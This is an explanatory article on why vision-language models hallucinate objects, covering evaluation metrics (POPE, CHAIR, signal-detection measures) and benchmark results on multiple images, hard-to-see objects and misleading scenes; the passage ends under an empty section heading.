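# What makes vision-language models hallucinate objects: more images, hard-to-see objects, misleading scenes and misleading text

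## What counts as a visual hallucination, and how is it measured?

A vision-language model is a language model that also takes images as input. People use these models to describe photographs, read scanned documents and answer questions about pictures. Sometimes a model makes a fluent, plausible claim that the image does not support, such as mentioning a bench that isn't there or denying that there is a bicycle when one is in plain view. Such an unsupported claim is called a visual hallucination.

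Definitions of hallucination vary in breadth. *A Survey of Multimodal Hallucination Evaluation and Detection* (Chen, Min and colleagues, 2025) counts any inconsistency with the input or with established knowledge about the world, so a model that mistakes the Louvre for the Egyptian pyramids also hallucinates. *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning* (Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues, 2018) counts only objects that a caption names but the scene lacks. It treats a missed object as a different failure, since a caption is a summary and isn't expected to list everything. That reasoning doesn't apply to direct questions. If someone asks whether a photo shows a bicycle and the model wrongly says no, it has made a false claim about the photo.

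### How a model reads an image

A language model represents each token, a word or piece of a word, as a vector, which is a long list of numbers. An image must also be turned into vectors before the model can use it. *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026) gives the figures for Google's Gemma 3 (2025). The model cuts an image of 896 by 896 pixels into patches of 14 by 14 pixels, which makes a grid of 64 by 64, or 4,096 patches. A vision encoder, a separate neural network with about 417 million parameters, turns each patch into a vector. Averaging neighbouring vectors shrinks the grid to 16 by 16. A linear projection then turns the remaining 256 vectors into visual tokens, which have the same length as the language model's text vectors.

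According to *A failure of Imagination* (2026), visual tokens in Qwen2.5-VL, a family of models from Alibaba, enter the language model's context like the vectors of any other token. The model then generates its answer one token at a time, using both the image and the text. No step in this process lists the objects in the picture or checks the finished answer against it. The model answers "yes" because "yes" is the more likely next word, given the visual tokens, the question and what it learned in training about kitchens and streets.

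Each of Gemma 3's visual tokens compresses a square of 56 by 56 pixels, so a coffee cup 20 pixels wide shares its token with much of the table around it. The amount of compression varies between models. *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes a component that merges four neighbouring vectors into one visual token. According to Anthropic's *Vision* documentation, Claude models use one visual token per block of 28 by 28 pixels, or 1,296 for an image of 1,000 by 1,000, and the newer ones scale down any image that would need more than 4,784. OpenAI's *Image input token and cost calculator* uses patches of 32 by 32 pixels. Some recent models have no separate encoder. For example, the 12-billion-parameter model in Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) projects raw patches of 48 by 48 pixels directly into the language model.

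### Two errors, and two ways to count them

A model asked whether an object is present can make two kinds of error. It can say that an absent object is present, which is a false positive, or that a present object is absent, which is a false negative. Which error does more harm depends on the use. For example, someone who cannot see the stairs and asks whether there is a handrail would much rather the model miss a handrail than report one that isn't there.

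The most direct test is to ask a model whether an object is in an image. In *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, Li, Du and colleagues (2023) asked five models questions such as "Is there a chair in the image?", with equal numbers of present and absent objects. Papers such as *Beyond Logits* (2026) still use their benchmark, POPE. Scoring looks simple, since a program only has to compare each yes or no with the annotation.

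Even that step can go wrong. Jayakumar and Thilak (2026), in *Token-Set Choice Confounds POPE*, gave 3,000 such questions to LLaVA-1.5-7B, an open model from 2023, and read the same outputs in two ways. The model's vocabulary has separate entries for words that follow a space, and one reading compared the scores for "yes" and "no" entries that the model never produced at that position. By this reading the model answered yes to 76.0% of the questions, compared with 45.2% when the reading used the entries it did produce. Jayakumar and Thilak could not establish whether any published result rests on the faulty reading, because none of the six papers they surveyed describes how the answers were read.

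The other approach lets the model describe the image freely and then checks the objects it names. Rohrbach and colleagues built a measure called CHAIR (Caption Hallucination Assessment with Image Relevance) for this purpose. A program reduces each noun to the singular, maps synonyms onto 80 object classes ("player" counts as "person"), and looks the result up in the image's annotations and in captions that people wrote for the same image. The images come from MSCOCO, a large collection of annotated everyday photographs. Two fractions come out:

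- CHAIRi = hallucinated objects / all objects mentioned
- CHAIRs = sentences with a hallucinated object / all sentences

If a caption names five objects and one of them is not in the image, its CHAIRi is 20%. The captioning models of 2018 hallucinated at least one object in 7.4% to 17.7% of their captions on the main test set.

Both fractions count only false positives, not objects the model overlooks, so a model can improve its score by saying less. The wording of the request also affects the score. When Li and colleagues asked the 2023 LLaVA model for "a brief description" instead of "a short caption", the average length of its answers rose from 64 to 91 words and its CHAIRi rose from 10.5% to 18.8%. InstructBLIP, also from 2023, answered in about eight words, and its CHAIRi stayed below 3%. *Exploring Causes and Mitigation of Hallucinations in Large Vision Language Models* (2025) therefore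 also reports what share of the objects in the image the caption mentions, and *Not Blind but Silenced* (2026) gives every model the same request and length limit.

The two methods agreed fairly well when Li and colleagues compared them. Of 1,445 objects that MiniGPT-4 said were absent when asked, only 5 appeared in its descriptions, and it confirmed 961 of the 1,034 objects that it described. The comparison covers just two models from 2023, which Li and colleagues picked because their answers were reasonably balanced between yes and no. It also leaves out objects that a model would never mention in a description but affirms when a yes/no question names them in the prompt.

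### What accuracy hides

Suppose two models each answer 200 questions, 100 about present objects and 100 about absent ones. Model A misses 5 of the present objects and reports 35 of the absent ones as present. Model B misses 35 present objects and reports 5 absent ones as present. Both give 160 correct answers and score 80%, although Model A invents seven times as many objects as Model B.

Precision is the share of the model's yes answers that are correct. Recall, or the hit rate, is the share of present objects that the model reports. The yes rate is the share of all questions that the model answers with yes. A perfect model would have a yes rate of 50% on this test.

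| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 160/200 = 80% | 160/200 = 80% |
| Precision | 95/130 = 73.1% | 65/70 = 92.9% |
| Recall (hit rate) | 95/100 = 95% | 65/100 = 65% |
| False-positive rate | 35/100 = 35% | 5/100 = 5% |
| Yes rate | 130/200 = 65% | 70/200 = 35% |
| F1 | 0.83 | 0.76 |

The F1 scores in the last row can mislead. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, and Li and colleagues chose it as their main score. It doesn't count correct no answers, so it favours models that lean towards yes, which is the only reason model A scores higher than model B. MultiModal-GPT, one of the five models of 2023, said yes to every question in two of the three versions of the test. Half the correct answers were yes, so its accuracy was 50%, but its F1 was 66.67%. A model that always said no would also have an accuracy of 50%, but its F1 would be zero.

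There are simple fixes. *Analyzing and Mitigating Object Hallucination* (2025) adds the share of absent objects that a model correctly says are absent, and how far its yes rate is above or below 50%. The second measure would be +15 points for model A and −15 for model B. Chen and colleagues describe a benchmark that scores models by the harmonic mean of their recall on "yes" questions and their recall on "no" questions. This score is 0.77 for both A and B, and zero for a model that always gives the same answer.

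### Sensitivity and criterion

Signal detection theory goes a step further and separates how well a model tells present from absent from how ready it is to say yes. The theory, as *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) sums it up, models an observer who reports a signal whenever the evidence exceeds a threshold. Present objects give more evidence on average than absent ones, but the two distributions overlap, so any threshold lets some errors through. Sensitivity, written d' and pronounced "d prime", is the distance between the two distributions in units of their spread. The criterion, c, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between them. With H for the hit rate and F for the false-positive rate:

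- d' = z(H) − z(F)
- c = −(z(H) + z(F)) / 2

The function z converts a proportion into the value below which that proportion of a standard normal distribution lies. So z(0.5) is 0, z(0.95) is about 1.645 and z(0.35) is about −0.385. Model A has d' = 1.645 + 0.385 = 2.03 and c = −(1.645 − 0.385)/2 = −0.63. Model B has a hit rate of 0.65 and a false-positive rate of 0.05, which gives d' = 0.385 + 1.645 = 2.03 and c = +0.63. On this account, the two models are equally good at telling present objects from absent ones, but model A answers yes on much weaker evidence than model B does.

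*How Finely Can Vision-Language Models See Biology?* (2026), which applies the same formulas to recognizing individual animals, gives a rough scale: a d' of 0 is guessing, 1 corresponds to 69% accuracy, 2 to 84% and 3 to 93%. Those percentages assume a threshold in the middle. Models A and B would reach about 84% with such a threshold, so about four points of their shortfall come from where their thresholds are set rather than from how well they see.

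A condition that makes errors more frequent can therefore act in two ways. It can push the two distributions together, which lowers d', so the model is worse at telling them apart. Or it can leave the evidence unchanged and move the criterion, which makes the model more likely to answer yes or more likely to answer no. *Machine Psychometrics* (2026) makes the same distinction for hallucination in general. A sharper image might help in the first case, while rewording the question might be enough in the second. In experiments where language models judged texts, not images, *Represented but misread* (2026) found that attempts to shift the response bias mainly moved the criterion and left sensitivity roughly unchanged. It also found that the criterion depends on the prompt as well as the model, so a value of c means little without the wording of the question.

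*Co-Occurrence Priors Override Visual Spatial Evidence* (2026) reports an extreme case of a misplaced threshold, in a task about spatial relations instead of object presence. It examined how two vision-language models judged hazards on construction sites, and split their scores into a general offset towards reporting a hazard and a shift that depended on whether the image was "near" or "far". For the InternVL model, the offset was 8.03 and the shift 1.03, both in log-odds. The near images scored higher, so the model had picked up some information about distance, but every far image still scored on the hazard side of the threshold. A tally of yes and no answers would show almost no sensitivity, so when the threshold is this far off, d' calculated from those answers can understate what the model has picked up from the image.

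The formulas also break down when a rate is exactly 0 or 1, because z becomes infinite, so researchers usually add a small correction to the counts. The simple version of d' assumes that both distributions have the same spread. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026) found unequal spreads in every language model it tested, and when spreads are unequal, d' can change slightly even if only the threshold has moved.

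A less obvious problem arises when a test replaces its absent objects with ones the model is more likely to report. Suppose model B now reports 20 of them instead of 5, and still finds 65 of the present objects. Its d' falls from 2.03 to 1.23 and its c from 0.63 to 0.23. Both measures fall even though only the absent objects changed, and we can't tell from them whether the model has trouble seeing whether the new objects are there or guesses from the rest of the scene.

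### Four conditions that make errors more frequent

The first condition, visual context scale, is the number of images that accompany one question. For example, someone might upload ten photos of a holiday flat and ask whether any of them shows a smoke detector. The photo with the detector is as clear as it would be alone, but the other nine are distractor images, which contain nothing relevant to the question. Ten images is well below the limit of 600 per request that Anthropic sets for most of its models.

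Perceptual difficulty is how hard an object is to see because of its size, its partial concealment or the quality of the image. An example is a bunch of keys partly hidden under a newspaper at the far end of a room. Some of the difficulty can arise inside the model. The *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) notes that resizing images to a fixed resolution can make small objects disappear, and addresses this by cutting large images into crops. A test item in which an object is present but hard to see is called a hard positive.

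Contextual bias is the tendency to answer from what a scene usually contains. Min, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Grained Multi-Image Object Hallucination Benchmark*, give the example of a kitchen, which suggests a frying pan even when there isn't one. A kitchen without a frying pan, paired with a question about frying pans, is a hard negative.

Misleading text contradicts the image or contains a false assumption about it, as when a user sends a picture of an empty garden and asks what colour the dog's collar is. The text can also be in the image itself, such as a label reading "pear" stuck on an apple.

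Extra images and misleading text can cause both false negatives and false positives. Hard positives can only produce false negatives, because the object is always present, and hard negatives can only produce false positives, because it is always absent. A set of only hard positives therefore gives a hit rate but no false-positive rate, and computing d' requires both.

Researchers often call such test items adversarial, meaning that they were chosen to be difficult. In much of machine learning, the word instead describes an image whose pixels an algorithm has altered to force a mistake, often too slightly for a person to notice. Min and colleagues, who vary the number of images, perceptual difficulty and contextual bias, describe their conditions as "challenging but realistic". They pick images from existing photo collections, for instance ones in which the object is small, or in which the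 things that usually appear with it are present but the object is not. Such images have to be selected deliberately because ordinary collections contain few of them. In the uncurated test sets of *Shift-Reliance Alignment* (2026), questions with a misleading context made up 2.2% of the items. An error rate on adversarial items is therefore a poor guide to how often a model goes wrong on ordinary photos.

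## How much does each visual condition lower accuracy in the same test?

A fair comparison of the conditions requires testing the same models with the same kinds of question. Min and colleagues come closest with MIOH (Multi-Image Object Hallucination), a June 2026 benchmark that covers every condition except misleading text. They tested 29 models. On questions about whether an object was present, average accuracy was 62.4% on easy items, 51.9% on hard negatives, 51.5% on hard positives and 30.0% with eight images. At face value, using eight images lowers accuracy by about three times as many percentage points as either of the other conditions.

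Those averages mostly describe small open models. Only two of the 29 models, OpenAI's GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, are commercial, and no model in the test is newer than 2025. Many of the others are closely related, including seven versions of InternVL3.5 and nine models from the LLaVA family.

### What the questions ask

MIOH has 3,484 multiple-choice questions and 11,732 images. The questions cover four tasks: whether an object is present (existence), how many there are (counting), whether it has some property such as a colour (attribute), and where it is relative to something else (position). Each task has three kinds of question. Comprehensive questions are about the whole set of images, such as whether any contains a zebra. Comparative questions are about differences between images, such as which one has more cars. Selective questions require the model to find the image that fits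 a description.

Min and colleagues use these kinds of questions to diagnose why a model fails. A model that fails at all of them probably doesn't recognize the object. If it can tell that there is a zebra somewhere but not in which image, its problem is keeping track of what belongs to which image. Selective questions were the hardest, with an average accuracy of 34.2%, and only 26.7% for attributes. But a selective question about four images has five possible answers, while a question about whether any image contains the object has four, one of which is "I don't know", so a model that guesses will score lower on selective questions.

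The photos for the existence and counting questions come from COCO-ReM, a re-annotated version of MSCOCO that adds many objects the original annotators missed. If a chair in the background were unlabelled, a model that correctly said yes to it would be recorded as giving a false positive. Min and colleagues used a program to generate over 26,000 questions, and three annotators reviewed each one. About 20,000 passed, and the benchmark is a sample of those.

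### Selecting the hard items

Two filters select the hard positives. The first uses the annotations to keep objects whose bounding box (the rectangle drawn around an object) is small relative to the image, or whose outline suggests they are partly covered. The second uses CLIP, a model that scores how well a text fits an image.

In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) trained CLIP on 400 million images from the internet and their accompanying texts. CLIP has one encoder for images and one for texts, and each turns its input into a vector. Each training step takes a batch of N images and their N texts. Training raises the cosine similarity of the N real pairs and lowers that of the other N² − N possible pairs. Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, so it is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if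 they are at right angles. With a batch of 32,768 pairs, each image has one right text and 32,767 wrong ones. After training, a picture of a dog and the words "a photo of a dog" have vectors that point in similar directions.

Min and colleagues measure how similar each photo is to the text "A photo of [object]". A photo that contains the object but has unusually low similarity becomes a hard positive, and a photo that lacks the object but has high similarity becomes a hard negative. To find other hard negatives, they calculate how often pairs of objects appear together in MSCOCO's training photos and use this to find scenes that suggest the absent object.

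Neither condition fully isolates one cause of error. A low CLIP score can reflect a strange viewpoint or partial visibility, but it can also reflect an unusual setting, and a clearly visible object in an unexpected place tests contextual bias more than perception. A high CLIP score can come from a look-alike object. One hard negative pairs a question about a keyboard with images of office-like rooms and of other electronics, such as game consoles. A model that mistakes a console for a keyboard may have been misled by the console's shape, not by the room. A high score can also mean that the annotators overlooked an object that is present.

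CLIP's own weaknesses affect the selection too. At least one of the tested models, a version of Mantis-8B, uses CLIP as its vision encoder, so the filter could select for images that are harder for that model than for others. The cut-offs for size, occlusion and similarity are unpublished, so we don't know how small an object had to be to count as small. The hard positives do not include deliberately blurred or degraded photos.

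For visual context scale, Min and colleagues planned versions of the same question with 2, 4, 8 and 10 images. Their results table has only one column for this condition, which they describe as eight images. The sample questions in the easy condition have two or four images, so the baseline seems to be a few images rather than one. Without scores for each number of images, we can't tell whether accuracy declines steadily or drops suddenly at some point.

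### What the scores show

The average accuracy of the tested models, in per cent, was:

| Task | Easy | Hard negatives | Hard positives | Eight images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existence | 62.4 | 51.9 | 51.5 | 30.0 |
| Attribute | 37.5 | 32.9 | 31.3 | 26.9 |
| Position | 46.9 | 35.2 | 45.2 | 22.2 |
| Counting | 24.3 | 29.5 | 27.0 | 20.5 |

Average accuracy is lowest with eight images in every task. The order of the other two conditions depends on the task. Hard negatives and hard positives lower accuracy about equally on existence questions, but on position questions hard negatives lower it by 11.7 points and hard positives by only 1.7. The 1.7-point drop is an average, and 13 of the 29 models answered position questions better on hard positives than on easy items.

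The two commercial models score much higher, and the pattern of their losses is different:

| Model and task | Easy | Hard negatives | Hard positives | Eight images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, existence | 91.4 | 88.6 | 78.4 | 55.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, existence | 83.0 | 81.5 | 80.7 | 56.4 |
| GPT-5, attribute | 65.8 | 62.4 | 57.0 | 45.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, attribute | 62.9 | 57.1 | 64.3 | 47.5 |
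| GPT-5, position | 88.5 | 70.3 | 75.5 | 34.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, position | 80.8 | 66.4 | 81.4 | 37.6 |
| GPT-5, counting | 55.0 | 54.3 | 51.5 | 35.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, counting | 64.4 | 66.4 | 59.4 | 40.0 |

Hard negatives lowered accuracy on existence questions by only 2.8 points for GPT-5 and 1.5 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, compared with 10.5 for the average model. Both models were still susceptible to contextual bias, because hard negatives lowered their accuracy on position questions by 18.2 and 14.4 points. Hard positives lowered GPT-5's existence score by 13 points but Gemini's by only 2.3. Using eight images greatly lowered both models' accuracy in all four tasks.

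The open models' unrounded existence scores all fit whole numbers of correct answers out of 300 easy questions, 200 hard negatives, 220 hard positives and 150 questions with eight images. If those are the true totals, a score of 55% on the eight-image questions has a margin of error of about 8 points either way. The gap between GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on those questions could therefore be noise, as could GPT-5's loss of 2.8 points on hard negatives. GPT-5's losses of 13 and 36 points are too large to be noise. The unequal totals also mean that the conditions can't consist of exactly the same questions with one thing changed.

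The open models differ far more than one would expect from the averages. Ovis2.5-9B fell from 78.0% on easy existence questions to 23.0% on hard negatives. Four models scored higher on hard negatives, including one version of InternVL3.5-8B, which rose from 34.0% to 55.5%. The misleading scenes are unlikely to have improved its perception. If "none" is more often the right answer among the hard negatives, models that tend to answer "none" would score higher on them, while models that tend to name something would score lower. That would be a difference in criterion, which accuracy alone can't distinguish from a difference in sensitivity.

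Some scores are too low for poor vision to explain. MiniCPM-Llama3-V-2.5 got 4.7% on existence questions with eight images and 4.4% on easy counting questions, while random guessing would score several times higher. The model may often have chosen "I don't know" or answered in a form that the scoring program could not read.

Min and colleagues also combined hard positives with hard negatives. They describe the effect as additive, with larger drops than either condition causes alone. For existence questions, adding the two average losses would predict a drop of 21.4 points, to about 41%. But they show the combined results only as colours in a heatmap, and a drop larger than either loss can still be smaller than their sum. They report no results for hard items combined with eight images, where it would be most useful to know whether the conditions make each other worse.

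### Counting, and the two kinds of error

Counting doesn't fit the pattern, because accuracy rises from 24.3% on easy items to 27.0% on hard positives and 29.5% on hard negatives in Min and colleagues' table. Of the 29 models, 25 count better on hard negatives than on easy items. Yet Min and colleagues write that counting shows "only a marginal decline" under both hard conditions. They attribute this to a floor effect, in which models count so badly on easy items that harder ones can hardly lower the score.

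A floor effect can explain why a score doesn't fall, but not why it rises. It also doesn't apply to GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose scores on the easy counting questions, 55.0% and 64.4%, had plenty of room to fall. On hard negatives they scored 54.3% and 66.4%. A more likely explanation is that the hard-negative questions are easier in some other way. For instance, if some of the images show a station without a train, there are fewer trains to count. Whatever the reason, the easy items are a poor baseline, so the counting scores don't show that misleading scenes leave counting unharmed.

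None of the scores separates false positives from false negatives. For a yes/no question about a single image, the condition determines which error is possible. But MIOH's questions about several images can include any number of hard images, so one wrong answer can contain both errors. For example, a model asked which image contains a keyboard might pick the one with a game console and overlook the real keyboard in another.

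Min and colleagues say that the drops in existence accuracy lead to false negatives, which fits the hard positives but not the hard negatives. Their examples include both false negatives and false positives, but don't show how often each occurs. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro both failed to confirm that dark grey bowls were in the images. When the task was to find a cow behind a dog and the right answer was "none of the above", both models picked an image anyway. In one of the wrong images a zebra was mistaken for a cow, and in another a dog and a cow were in the wrong arrangement.

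### Could guessing explain the drop with eight images?

If a question about eight images has more answer options than a question about two, a correct guess is less likely, and accuracy falls even if the model sees just as well. The sample questions in the supplement by Min and colleagues suggest that this may happen. Questions that ask which of two images contains something have four options (image 1, image 2, both or neither), and those about four images have five. The supplement has no sample with eight images, but if each image had its own option, plus "none of the above", there would be nine options. The chance of guessing correctly would then be 11%, compared with 25% for two images and 20% for four. Other questions, such as whether any image contains the object, could keep the same options for any number of images.

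A standard correction estimates how much of a score goes beyond guessing:

- corrected score = (accuracy − chance) / (1 − chance)

Corrected for guessing among four options, an accuracy of 62.4% on easy existence questions becomes (0.624 − 0.25) / 0.75, or about 50%. The 30.0% with eight images becomes 7% if there are still four options, 12.5% if there are five and 21% if there are nine. The correction is crude because it assumes that a model either knows the answer or picks one at random. Still, even with nine options, the corrected score falls by more than half, so a change in the number of options could account for some of the drop but not most of it.

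### Errors add up over several images

There is another reason to expect lower scores with more images, and it involves no failure to handle them together. Suppose a model looks at one image at a time and wrongly reports an absent object in 2% of cases. Someone then asks whether the object is in any of eight images, none of which contains it. The model gets this right only if it avoids a false positive on all eight. If the errors are independent, the probability of that is 0.98⁸, or about 85%. In general, with a false-positive rate p per image and n images:

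- false-positive rate for the whole set = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

A model with a 2% error rate per image would make at least one error in 4% of sets of two images, 8% of sets of four and 15% of sets of eight. At 8.3% per image, it would make at least one error in about half of all sets of eight. The error rate per set grows more slowly if errors tend to occur together, for example because the model misreads the same background in every photo.

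Unlike false positives, false negatives become slightly rarer with extra images. Suppose the object is in one of the eight images, and the model misses it 10% of the time. The model answers no only if it misses the object and also avoids a false positive on the other seven images. The probability of that is 0.10 × 0.98⁷, or 8.7%. However, some of the correct answers are now right by luck, because the model missed the object but falsely detected it in another image. If the object is in several of the images, false negatives become rarer still, because the model has several chances to find it.

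MIOH also includes questions about whether an object is in all the images, and for these the effect is reversed, because missing the object in one image is enough to make the answer wrong. A model that finds a present object 90% of the time would find it in all eight images only 43% of the time. More images should therefore push a model towards false positives on "any" questions and false negatives on "all" questions, and an average over both kinds hides this difference.

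### One joint question or several separate ones

Min and colleagues tested whether accumulation fully explains the errors. They asked the models each existence question in two ways. The joint version gave the model all the images and asked whether the object was in any of them. The separate version asked about one image at a time and then combined the answers. The separate version was more accurate for every model they compared. They conclude that showing several images at once causes more errors than accumulation alone predicts.

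Separate questions accumulate errors as the formula describes, since one false positive on any image makes the combined answer wrong. If that were the only problem, the joint question should do no worse than the separate ones, so something about handling the images together seems to lower accuracy. *More Images, More Problems?* (2026) offers a possible explanation. It found that in a LLaVA-OneVision model given four images, the deeper layers mostly relate parts of the same image to each other, not parts of different images.

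*QG-CoC* (2025) found that a model answered questions about several images more accurately when it was first given a separate caption for each image than when it was given one summary of the whole set. The task is different, and the gain is in overall accuracy, but the result is consistent with the one above.

One reason to doubt that the joint question makes models worse at seeing is the answer format. MIOH's usual joint question distinguishes between "yes, all of them" and "yes, in some", so a model that notices the object but picks the wrong yes gets no credit. The separate questions only need a yes or a no for each image. If the joint questions in this comparison kept the usual options, models had an extra way to get them wrong.

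The other is that combining separate answers makes a yes more likely, because one yes is enough to make the combined answer yes. Whether that raises accuracy depends on how many of the sets contain the object. In an invented example, a model has a false-positive rate of 15% and a false-negative rate of 1% with separate questions, and rates of 5% and 20% with the joint question. If half the sets contain the object, separate questions are more accurate, at 92% versus 87.5%. If only a fifth do, the joint question is more accurate, at 92% versus 87.8%.

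The advantage in MIOH could therefore come partly from a shift in the criterion for saying an object is present. Reporting false positives and false negatives separately would show whether it does. The accuracies appear only as bars in a chart, so the direction of the result is clearer than its size.

### Are more accurate models less robust?

Min and colleagues also claim a "fundamental trade-off" between accuracy on easy questions and robustness under the harder conditions. Open models that scored higher on easy questions tended to lose more accuracy. The two best, Qwen2-VL-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, lost 27.2% and 21.8%.

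But a model that starts near chance can't lose much accuracy, so a small drop doesn't show that it is robust. A model that always picked the first option would lose almost nothing. The single-image version of the smallest LLaVA-OneVision model scored 27.7% on easy existence questions and 40.0% with eight images. Judged by its drop in accuracy, it would be the most robust model in that comparison.

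Open models that scored higher on easy existence questions lost more accuracy, on average, when given eight images. The eleven that scored at least 70% on the easy questions averaged 79.9% there and 30.4% with eight images, a loss of almost 50 points. The other fifteen with an eight-image score fell from an average of 48.3% to 26.2%, a loss of 22 points. The stronger group lost more because it started higher and nearly all the models ended up with low scores. The stronger group still finished slightly ahead, whereas we would expect it to finish below the weaker group if accuracy came at the expense of robustness.

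Scores on hard positives and hard negatives stay further above chance, and there the two Qwen models' losses are close to average. On existence questions, Qwen2-VL-7B lost 11.8 points on hard negatives and 10.9 on hard positives, and Qwen2.5-VL-7B lost 8.0 and 10.4. The average model lost 10.5 and 10.9. The Qwen models' exceptional losses, about 56 points each, came with eight images. Some strong models do lose accuracy sharply, as Ovis2.5-9B did on hard negatives, but not all do. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro both scored higher on easy existence questions than most open models, yet with eight images they lost far less than the Qwen models.

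The related claim, that larger models are no more robust, rests on a narrow range of sizes. The open models whose names state a size have between 0.5 and 9 billion parameters, and the sizes used for GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro are estimates. Size is also a poor guide to the easy scores. Four versions of InternVL3.5-8B, each trained differently, scored 34.0%, 72.0%, 76.0% and 76.7% on the same easy existence questions.

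## Why do more images lead to more errors?

Using eight images lowered accuracy more than any other condition in MIOH, and models did better when they got the images one at a time. Neither result shows why, because adding an image to a prompt usually changes three things at once. The input gets longer, since each image adds visual tokens. The prompt contains more distractor images. The model may also have to combine facts from several images to answer.

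One of ten photos of a flat may be enough to show a model that the flat has a smoke detector. If the question is how many smoke detectors there are, the input is just as long, but the model has to find each one and add them up. If input length were the only cause of errors, the model would get both questions wrong about equally often.

### Finding the right image

*Visual Haystacks* (Wu, Biamby and colleagues, 2024) was an early test of retrieval. It gave models sets of everyday photos and asked questions such as whether the photo with the truck also has a dog. Only one photo in the set has a truck, but others may have a dog, so a model can recognize every object and still answer about the wrong photo. Yes and no are correct equally often, so guessing scores 50%.

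| Accuracy (%) | 1 photo | 10 photos | 100 photos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 88.4 | 71.9 | 57.4 |
| GPT-4o | 82.5 | 68.2 | 55.3 |
| Object detector, one photo at a time | 90.2 | 86.9 | 77.5 |

The detector in the last row is a program that only locates objects. It searched each photo for a truck, chose the photo with the highest confidence score, and then looked for a dog there. It processed each photo separately, so its 13-point loss must come from having more chances to pick the wrong photo. If Gemini picks the wrong photo about as often as the detector does, those mistakes account for less than half of its 31-point loss.

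Length alone doesn't explain the rest very well either. Older haystack tests asked models to find a written sentence pasted onto one frame of a long video, and models did this almost perfectly, so a long input evidently doesn't stop a model from finding something conspicuous. The position of the photo also matters, with losses of up to 25% in unfavourable places. Gemini 1.5 Pro did best when the relevant photo came early, and GPT-4o did worst when it was in the middle.

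Wu and colleagues also asked questions about two or three relevant photos, such as whether all the images with a truck also have a dog. In one version, they removed all the irrelevant photos. Accuracy dropped sharply between one relevant photo and two, then fell much less, or levelled off, between two and three. Each step adds one photo's worth of visual tokens, but only the first introduces the need to combine information from several photos. This suggests that combining the information is what models find difficult, although weak models' accuracy may also level off because it has little room left to fall.

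Combining information from relevant photos and ignoring irrelevant ones seem to be partly separate skills. GPT-4o did best when models were given only the two or three relevant photos. When irrelevant photos were added, Gemini 1.5 Pro did better, scoring 73.3% to GPT-4o's 68.5% on sets of five photos and 67.0% to 57.8% on sets of 100.

### Smaller sets of images

*MIHBench* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested sets of two to six images, a more realistic number than 100 for one question. Mantis, an open model from 2024, had to say whether an object was in every image of a set. The object was in every image in half the sets and missing only from the last image in the other half. Performance generally fell as the sets grew, but not at every step.

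The accumulation of errors across images could alone cause a decline like this. If a model judged each image separately and was right 90% of the time, its accuracy on these sets would fall from 86% with two images to 74% with six. We can't tell from the curve for Mantis whether anything else contributed.

Ross, Bordes and colleagues (2025), in *What's in Common?*, kept the number of images at two. In their benchmark, Common-O, a model sees two scenes with three to seven objects each and must pick from a list the objects that appear in both. Most models were good at recognizing whether a single image contained a given object. On the two-scene task, the best model, GPT-4o, scored only 35%, and with 8 to 16 objects per scene, no model scored above about 1%.

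Much of this very large gap could come from the scoring. A question about one image needs one correct yes or no, while the two-scene question counts as correct only if the model's list matches the right one exactly, so each item on the list adds a chance of error, just as each extra image does. The result still suggests that models can fail without a long input, because two images are a short input by current standards.

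Training also seems to matter. Models trained on prompts with several images scored about three times as high on Common-O as models trained on single images. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of training, because Ross and colleagues joined the two scenes into one picture for the single-image models, and the two groups also differ in other ways.

### Distractors and spread

MIMIC (Multi-Image Model Insights and Challenges), the January 2026 benchmark in *More Images, More Problems?*, does more to vary the causes separately. In its main task, a model must give the exact number of objects of some kind across a set of photos. The set can include distractors, and the objects can all be in one photo or spread over several. MIMIC leaves out photos in which the labelled objects take up less than 5% of the frame, so tiny objects shouldn't explain the errors. The main analysis covers three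 families of open models from 2024: LLaVA-OneVision, Qwen2-VL and InternVL2.

When one photo held all the objects, going from 1 distractor to 34 lowered LLaVA-OneVision's accuracy from 79.0% to 66.5%. When the objects were in two photos, adding the same kind of distractor lowered it from 75.0% to 12.5%. The drop was five times as large with two photos, even though accuracy started only four points lower.

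Accumulated false positives can't easily produce that difference. Suppose each extra distractor has some fixed chance of making the count wrong, for instance because the model detects a chair that isn't there. A chance of about 0.5% per distractor would explain the whole drop when all the objects are in one photo, but it would have to be over 5% when they are in two. Yet whether a model detects a chair in a picture of a beach shouldn't depend on whether the real chairs are in one other photo or two. More likely, the distractors make it harder for the model to combine information from the two relevant photos.

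A weakness of this version of the task is that the total number of objects varies with the number of photos. Larger totals are harder to count, and models may favour small numbers because they are common in photographs. A second version, called balanced, always uses seven photos and fixes the number of objects at two, three or four, so that only the spread of objects across the photos changes.

Accuracy again fell steeply as the objects were spread over more photos. With four objects in four different photos, LLaVA-OneVision gave the right total only 9% of the time. Neither longer input nor more distractors can explain this drop. There were still seven photos, and the number of distractors fell from six when one photo held all the objects to three when four did.

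A small chance of error in each relevant photo seems unlikely to explain the 9% accuracy. The model would have to count a single object correctly in each of the four photos only about 55% of the time (0.55⁴ ≈ 9%), which seems too low given that it got 79.0% of the totals right when one photo held everything. Similar accuracy could also result if the model took its count from one or two photos and neglected the others. That would make the totals too low, but the exact-match scoring doesn't show whether the wrong totals were too low or too high.

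Accuracy also fell steeply when the models had to count several kinds of object at once. Part of that drop is unavoidable if an answer is marked correct only when every count is right, but the drop also fits the idea that models struggle to keep track of several things.

### Is the input too long?

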